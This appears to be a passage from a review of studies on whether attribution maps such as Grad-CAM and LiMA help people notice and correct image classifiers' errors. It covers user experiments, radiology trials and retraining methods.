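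On misclassified ImageNet photographs, people correctly identified the true class's Grad-CAM map 30.0% of the time. They did no better when told the photograph's true class (27.2%). Participants therefore mostly couldn't pick out the true class's map, though comparing it with the predicted class's map is an obvious way to study an error.

The participants had little experience of machine learning and spent about seven minutes on a Grad-CAM study, so specialists might do better. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises the design of the questions, though its criticism mainly concerns methods that compare an image with learned example patches. The participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would give them up only for a classifier that was at least 6.2% more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9% in a high-risk one.

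### Accepting or rejecting a label

A real user normally sees the predicted label and can compare it with the photograph. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested this situation with 320 people recruited online. Each person saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 network and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. A short definition and three sample photographs introduced each label.

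Nguyen and colleagues compared five groups of people. One group saw the test images with no map or training photographs. Three other groups also saw either a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that give the target class the highest confidence), or a map of the most eye-catching object, made by a program with no access to the classifier. The fifth group saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. The classifier had labeled a third of the test images correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail.

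| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group scored lower than that on the dog images. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant, so people did about as well with a map that contained no information about the classifier as with the others.

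The similar photographs worked better on ImageNet because they gave people something to compare the image with. For example, when the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird didn't have. A heat map usually marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong. With dog breeds, the similar photographs often showed a breed that people couldn't distinguish from the true one. These photographs and Extremal Perturbation each made people significantly less accurate than the confidence score alone. On the adversarial dog images, every kind of explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

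The maps look more useful when the results exclude adversarial images and are weighted by how often each kind of image occurs in ImageNet. A rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8%. The overall gain doesn't show that people caught more errors, because most labels in this setting are right and people with explanations generally accepted more of them, which may account for some of the gain.

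Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time. The groups are too small to support firm conclusions, but the other ImageNet participants also did better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

In medicine, a map has to counter doctors' strong tendency to follow the computer's suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists.

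Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the effect of a Grad-CAM map from that of the classifier's diagnosis. In their study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They judged each image first without the map, then with it, and later received the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. The classifier was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

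| | Image alone | After the map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Classifier wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

When the classifier was right, participants' accuracy improved only after they saw the diagnosis. When it was wrong, most of the drop in accuracy came after they saw the map but before they saw the diagnosis, and students' accuracy fell more than that of qualified radiographers. The changes for wrong diagnoses were not statistically significant, but the map did significantly lower accuracy on X-rays with a real abnormality. Participants saw the map before they knew which diagnosis it was meant to support, so the experiment doesn't show how well a map helps people check a stated diagnosis. Many of them also took part on a phone.

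In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students AI diagnoses together with explanations. The participants assessed eight kinds of explanation, including heat maps, boxes, written reports and chatbots, as well as a diagnosis with no explanation. Half of the diagnoses were wrong, and participants trusted 50% of the wrong ones. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. They also scored 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, below the 3.24 for no explanation. But each kind of explanation came with only one wrong diagnosis, so an unusually difficult X-ray could account for the heat maps' poor result.

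Explaining the classifier's uncertainty may help with some errors. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model that also gave an uncertainty score. They agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explanations of the uncertainty then lowered their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty and raised it in correct ones. The paper reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the hardest to catch.

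*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a systematically biased model with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. This drop combines the effects of the model and its explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves lowered accuracy.

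Other experiments favour the maps. In the most relevant one, by Senoner and colleagues (2024), radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a map than with the model's output alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, which is what a map should help them do. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites this experiment against the critics.

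Two further gains are harder to interpret because the results don't separate right predictions from wrong ones. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations; 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists went from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM maps. They had already read the same 912 images once without maps, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement.

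The kind of explanation and the user's experience also seem to matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which explanations of image features improved radiologists' accuracy more than explanations based on typical examples did. This is the reverse of what Nguyen and colleagues found on ImageNet. The paper also describes a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

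Asking doctors whether they trust a model gives even less consistent answers. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after 86.7% of their evaluations of Grad-CAM maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five distrusted the model completely, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Neither result shows whether the experts could have caught a wrong prediction. The blood-cell paper treats expert agreement as a sign of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

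### Whether people should judge the maps

In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues argue that explanations "should be evaluated not by humans but by objective faithfulness metrics". They reason that an attribution map describes what influenced the classifier, which people can't see by looking at the photograph. They use the clownfish map as an example.

People in the HIVE studies found most explanations of wrong predictions convincing, so their approval is poor evidence of what a network used. A faithfulness score is equally poor evidence that a map helps people. Colin and colleagues compared each method's deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, with its usefulness to people and found at most a weak relation, and possibly a negative one. In the tasks with huskies and leaves, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

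Measures of whether a map falls on the object were no better at predicting people's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and almost none in their other three comparisons. Kim and colleagues also found no meaningful relation.

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Does the classifier's output depend on the marked regions? | Masking the regions, or planting a known cue |
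| Does the map convince people? | Ratings of trust or agreement |
| Does the map help people notice errors? | Accepting or rejecting predictions, with a comparison group that sees no map |
| Does the map help people understand the classifier? | Predicting its output on new images |

A good result on one of these tests can't replace the others. The map of the eye-catching object helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did, although it was made without the classifier and so couldn't be faithful to it. Chen and colleagues also make claims that only experiments with people can test. They say LiMA's maps are clearer than those of other methods, and they expect its importance values to improve human understanding.

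### Explanations found by search

No published user study seems to have tested SMDL, LiMA or PhaseWin. Extremal Perturbation is a similar method that searches for the 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels that together give the highest confidence, then adds up the four masks. Of the maps that Nguyen and colleagues tested, it gave users the highest average score on ImageNet and the lowest on dog breeds. A search for high confidence therefore doesn't guarantee a helpful map, but this result may not apply to LiMA, which ranks regions one by one, unlike Extremal Perturbation.

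Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) ran the closest test of subset search in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. Their beam search over 49 patches often found more than one sufficient set of patches in the same photograph. On average, an image had nearly two such sets with no patch in common. A single heat map can't show this, so they arranged the sets in a graph. Each top node is a small sufficient set, and each step down removes one patch and gives the classifier's new confidence.

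In one study, 100 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and predicted which copy the classifier would give higher confidence. They answered significantly more questions correctly with a graph showing several combinations of regions than with either of two ordinary kinds of map. This supports the idea that seeing several combinations helps people understand how regions interact. However, the graph shows almost the same information that participants had to predict, and the study didn't examine wrong predictions.

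LiMA is also difficult to apply to errors because its search needs the true class as the target, which someone checking whether a prediction is wrong doesn't know. The method can therefore help explain only errors that someone has already found. A user could run the search for several likely classes and compare the results, much as in the four-map task. But the PhaseWin tests showed that a search can often find strong support for both the wrong class and the true one, so both explanations might look convincing.

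A direct experiment would give people correctly and wrongly classified photographs with either no map, a Grad-CAM map, or search results for the leading classes. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's decision before and after they see the computer's output, and counting both the right decisions that become wrong and the mistakes the clinician corrects. Recording decisions this way would show whether search results help people reject wrong labels or just make them accept more labels, both right and wrong.

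## Whether an explanation of an error helps to correct it

An attribution map that doesn't help anyone judge a single label may still show the classifier's developers what to change. To test whether an explanation identifies the cause of an error, they can address the cause it points to and check whether such errors on new images decrease by more than they do after a similar change made without the explanation.

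### Three claims about a cause

Suppose a classifier labels an orchard oriole "hooded oriole", and the label becomes correct when someone masks a branch. That person might then make any of three claims:

1. Hiding the branch changes this prediction. One run of the classifier on the masked photograph can confirm it.
2. Branches cause many of the classifier's errors. Testing this means adding or removing branches in many photographs and counting the labels that change.
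3. The training photographs taught the classifier to treat branches as a sign of hooded orioles. Testing this means changing those photographs, training the classifier again and counting its errors on new images.

An attribution map bears directly only on the first claim. The second claim, that branches in general cause this error, may still be false, since this one branch may happen to resemble a hooded oriole's black throat. Even if branches do cause errors, they might do so by covering the markings that distinguish the two species. The third claim would then be false, because breaking the link between branches and labels in the training data wouldn't help.

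### Evidence that the photograph lacks

Masking can only remove evidence, but an error may occur because something is missing from the photograph. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) therefore copied in regions from a second image. They used the 7 by 7 grid of features in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They replaced the features of one cell in the misclassified image with those of a cell from an image of the desired class, then ran the rest of the network. They tried all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells, kept the best swap, and repeated the process until the label changed. On photographs of 200 bird species, changing the label took an average of 7.4 swaps for a randomly chosen species and 5.3 for a similar one.

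The network labelled one photograph of a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird". The red spot on the bird's wing was hard to see, and the search copied one in from another photograph. An attribution map of the original image could not have marked a spot that was barely visible. Still, adding a species' most distinctive feature would probably raise that species' score in almost any photograph, so a successful swap is only weak evidence about what caused the error.

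Goyal and colleagues tested whether the swaps could teach people, and did not try to correct the network. Graduate students learning to tell two species apart scored 78.8% on new photographs if their feedback included swaps, 74.3% if it included Grad-CAM maps, and 71.1% if they were told only that an answer was wrong. With 26 students, the advantage of swaps over Grad-CAM was far from statistically significant.

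Later work made the altered images more sensible. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, require both regions in a swap to show the same part, so that a head can't replace a leg. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, generate new content only inside a chosen region of the photograph. A user can then ask whether changing that region would be enough to change the label.

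### Concepts that recur across errors

The second claim is about a kind of evidence, such as snow or blur, which may look different in every photograph. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, built a library of 170 such concepts. For each one they collected 100 images with the concept and 100 without it, and found the direction in the network's internal features that best separated the two groups. To explain an error, their method looks for a small change along these directions that would correct the label. It chooses weights w to minimise

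loss(y, t(b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

where y is the true class, b(x) the features of the image, cᵢ the direction for concept i, and t the last part of the network. The penalties keep the number of concepts small. Limits on the weights prevent the method from adding a concept that is already present or removing one that is absent. For a zebra labelled "African hunting dog", the result was to add stripes and remove polka dots.

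Abid and colleagues tested the method on 20 networks with known faults. In each training set, one kind of animal always appeared with the same concept. For example, when every dog was in snow, the network failed on dogs without snow. The method ranked the responsible concept among its top three for 95% of the errors, compared with 2% for a random choice. On a control network without the fault, the figure was 4%, so the method wasn't just naming snow for every image of a dog.

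The medical results are less conclusive. A network trained only on frontal chest X-rays made mistakes on images taken from the side. For all 150 such errors, the main change the method proposed was removing the "lateral view" concept. But the test included no correctly classified side views, so the result doesn't show that the concept separates errors from successes. The method gave a more useful lead for a skin classifier. On 23 of 24 errors for one condition on dark skin, it listed dark skin among the three most harmful concepts, and the training set had only 24 dark-skin images of that condition, compared with 259 images of it on the lightest skin tones. The obvious correction would be to collect more dark-skin images, but Abid and colleagues left such corrections to future work, so they didn't measure whether acting on the explanations reduces errors.

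### Tracing an error to training images

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address the third claim by making maps of the training images instead of the misclassified one. They first look for the training images that affected the prediction. For any image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights shows how the weights would have to change to reduce the error on that image. The method compares the gradients of a training image and a test image:

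S = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image))

Suppose the classifier has two weights instead of millions, and the test image's gradient is (3, 4). A training image with the gradient (4, 3) has a cosine similarity S of 0.96 with the test image, so a training step on it should also reduce the test image's error. If the training image's gradient is (−4, −3), S is −0.96, and a step on it should make the error worse. The second stage takes the derivative of S with respect to each pixel of the training image, which gives a map of the regions that make the training step helpful or harmful.

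Bacha and George's main example is a sheep that ResNet-18 classified as a dog. The two most harmful training images were photographs of a dalmatian, which looked rather like the sheep, and of a dog with a sheep. The map of the second photograph highlighted the dog. They did not remove or mask these images and retrain the network, so nobody knows whether that would have corrected the classification.

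A map of the most influential training image can reveal a fault that an ordinary map of the misclassified image misses. Bacha and George added a red square to training photographs of sheep, and the network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM marked the sheep in a misclassified photograph because there was no square to mark, but the map of the most influential training image marked the square. They also varied the share of dog images with a patch from 0 to 100% and trained a new network each time. The more dogs had the patch, the more often the network mistook a ship with the patch for a dog. This second experiment establishes that the training data caused the errors, but the researchers had planted that cause themselves.

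They also tested the pixel maps on 1,000 pairs of a training image and a test image from CIFAR-10. They kept only part of the training image, took one more training step on it, and measured the change in the test image's loss, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Pixels kept | Most influential pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 40% | −0.052 | +0.050 |
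| 60% | −0.086 | −0.031 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The influential pixels did better than random ones at every level below 100%, though at 70% the difference could be due to chance. The test is only indirect evidence that the maps explain errors, because it used helpful training images, while the explanation of the sheep depends on harmful ones. It also measured the effect of a single step, which may differ from the effect of training without those pixels from the start. The 1,000 pairs came from only 50 test images, so they probably provide weaker evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would.

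Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, extend the idea to models that answer questions about images. They trace an answer to training examples, then to concepts inside the model, and finally to phrases and image regions. On one set of visual questions, removing the 256 most influential concepts changed 38.3% of a model's answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active concepts. Their analysis of errors compares one wrong answer with one right answer, and they leave correcting the training data to future work.

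If an explanation traces an error to certain training examples, removing them and retraining tests directly whether it helps to correct the error. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) proposes finding the training examples behind a set of failures and erasing their influence on the network. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) measures the benefit when the cause is wrong labels. It uses the trained network to flag suspicious examples, removes them and trains again. Test accuracy rose in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the improvement came from the choice of examples. This is the clearest successful correction among these studies, and it did not require an attribution map.

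### Subset search as a constraint on training

Three papers that share authors with SMDL and LiMA use subset search to change the network during training. *Where Not to Learn* uses an outline of the object in each training image. Every tenth step, LiMA ranks the regions that support the correct class. If the top region lies outside the outline, a penalty discourages the network from relying on it. A second penalty applies to later regions outside the outline, in proportion to how much each adds to the score. Both penalties apply only to images that the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75. The method therefore discourages correct predictions that rely on regions outside the object, and the network learns from its errors only through the ordinary training loss.

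The paper compares the results with plain fine-tuning and with three older methods that penalise gradients or Grad-CAM maps. It also includes two controls that use the same outlines but no attribution. One sometimes blanks out the background, and the other puts the object on a background from another photograph. The table gives the percentage of validation images classified correctly, averaged over three runs:

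| Images and network | Plain fine-tuning | Best older method | Blank background | New background | LiMA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.61 | 62.50 | 64.35 | 64.78 | 65.43 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.82 | 53.59 | 57.45 | 58.76 | 58.06 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.16 | 55.67 | 56.29 | 55.91 | 55.90 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.05 | 79.59 | 80.05 | 80.62 | 79.84 |
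| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.05 | 79.17 | 76.94 | 74.89 | 79.44 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.30 | 72.74 | 70.76 | 69.13 | 73.14 |

In all six rows, networks trained with the LiMA penalty made fewer errors on new images than networks given plain fine-tuning. The controls show that little of this improvement came from the search. The largest gain, nearly 15 points for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, also appeared when the training blanked out backgrounds. For the vision transformer on ImageNet-S, the penalty beat the better control by 2.5 points, mainly because both controls did worse than plain fine-tuning. The penalty had the best result in three rows and averaged 68.6%, compared with 67.6% and 67.3% for the controls. It also made each pass through the training data 1.8 to 10.9 times slower.

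Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, do without outlines. They reason that a network should rely on the same part of an object when someone flips or rotates the photograph. Their method runs the search on the original image and then on a transformed copy, where the corresponding regions should come first in the same order. For each step of the search, the penalty is the average over the other regions of

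max(0, score of the other region − score of the corresponding region + δ)

where δ is the margin by which the right region should win. This method, too, applies its penalty only to confident, correct predictions.

On ImageNet, a vision transformer classified 81.44% of images correctly before fine-tuning, 82.15% after plain fine-tuning and 82.58% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The best rival method, which aligns gradient-based maps, reached 82.51%. The 0.07-point lead is about 35 of the 50,000 validation images, and the paper does not report how much accuracy varies between training runs. In an ablation in the same paper, the full method reached only 82.18%, almost the same as plain fine-tuning.

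The gains were larger on harder photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, accuracy was 36.55% with plain fine-tuning, 39.12% with the best competing method and 40.87% with the penalty. On two convolutional networks, the method raised average accuracy on transformed images by 0.55 and 0.33 points, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.12 and 0.30 points.

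Better attribution scores didn't always come with fewer errors. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the penalty raised the vision transformer's insertion score from 0.450 to 0.684, while its accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. Jiao and colleagues measured insertion with the same kind of search they used in training, which favours their method.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to using an explanation of errors. For a photograph of a goose, its method searches for regions whose removal makes the network favour a rival class, such as "coot". It fills those regions with blurred or averaged content and trains the network to label the altered image "goose", so the network has to learn from the remaining evidence. The paper reports accuracy gains for CLIP of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.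 The search creates the errors used in training by removing evidence, but the gains are on new images.

### Counting new errors as well as repaired ones

A correction can fix most of a classifier's known errors and still lower its accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly. If retraining fixes eight of the ten errors but makes nine of the correct predictions wrong, accuracy falls to 89%.

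*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows that a model can learn to correct most of its failures while improving much less, or even getting worse, on other questions. Qi and Wang collected the failures of a model that answers yes-or-no questions about photographs, trained it on some and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out failures rose from 10.0% to 82.8%, but on questions not selected for failure it rose only from 87.4% to 92.4%. For questions containing a negation, the trained model answered 88.9% of the held-out failures correctly, but its accuracy on unselected questions fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. It had started to get negations about absent objects wrong.

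In a sample of 100 supposed errors, only 45 were clear mistakes by the model, while 37 had a wrong stored answer and 18 were ambiguous. Training on failures without checking the answers lowered accuracy on the unselected questions to 80.8%. The same risk applies to SMDL and LiMA when they search for the "true" class of a misclassified photograph, because if the label is wrong, the resulting map explains a mistake that the classifier didn't make.

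Qi and Wang also trained a version of the model on checked questions chosen without regard to whether the model had failed on them. Its accuracy on unselected questions was within a point of that of the version trained on failures, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing where the model went wrong therefore added little to its overall accuracy, although it did help on the failures.

Few studies both explain individual errors and reduce errors. Goyal and colleagues, Abid and colleagues, Bacha and George, and Yao and colleagues explained real mistakes using swapped regions, concepts or training images, but did not use these explanations to correct a network. The methods that improved accuracy on new images either applied penalties to predictions that were already correct, created their own errors by masking, or used no map. No published study seems to have used SMDL or LiMA maps of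 wrong predictions to change the training data and then counted the errors.

Such a study could start with two species that a classifier often confuses. If the maps for the wrong species repeatedly marked branches, the researchers would replace the branches in some of the training photographs and retrain the network. They would train a second network on photographs with the same number of random background changes. Both networks would then classify new photographs of the two species, including many like those that the original network got right. If replacing the branches led to fewer errors in total than the random changes did, the maps would have identified something worth correcting.
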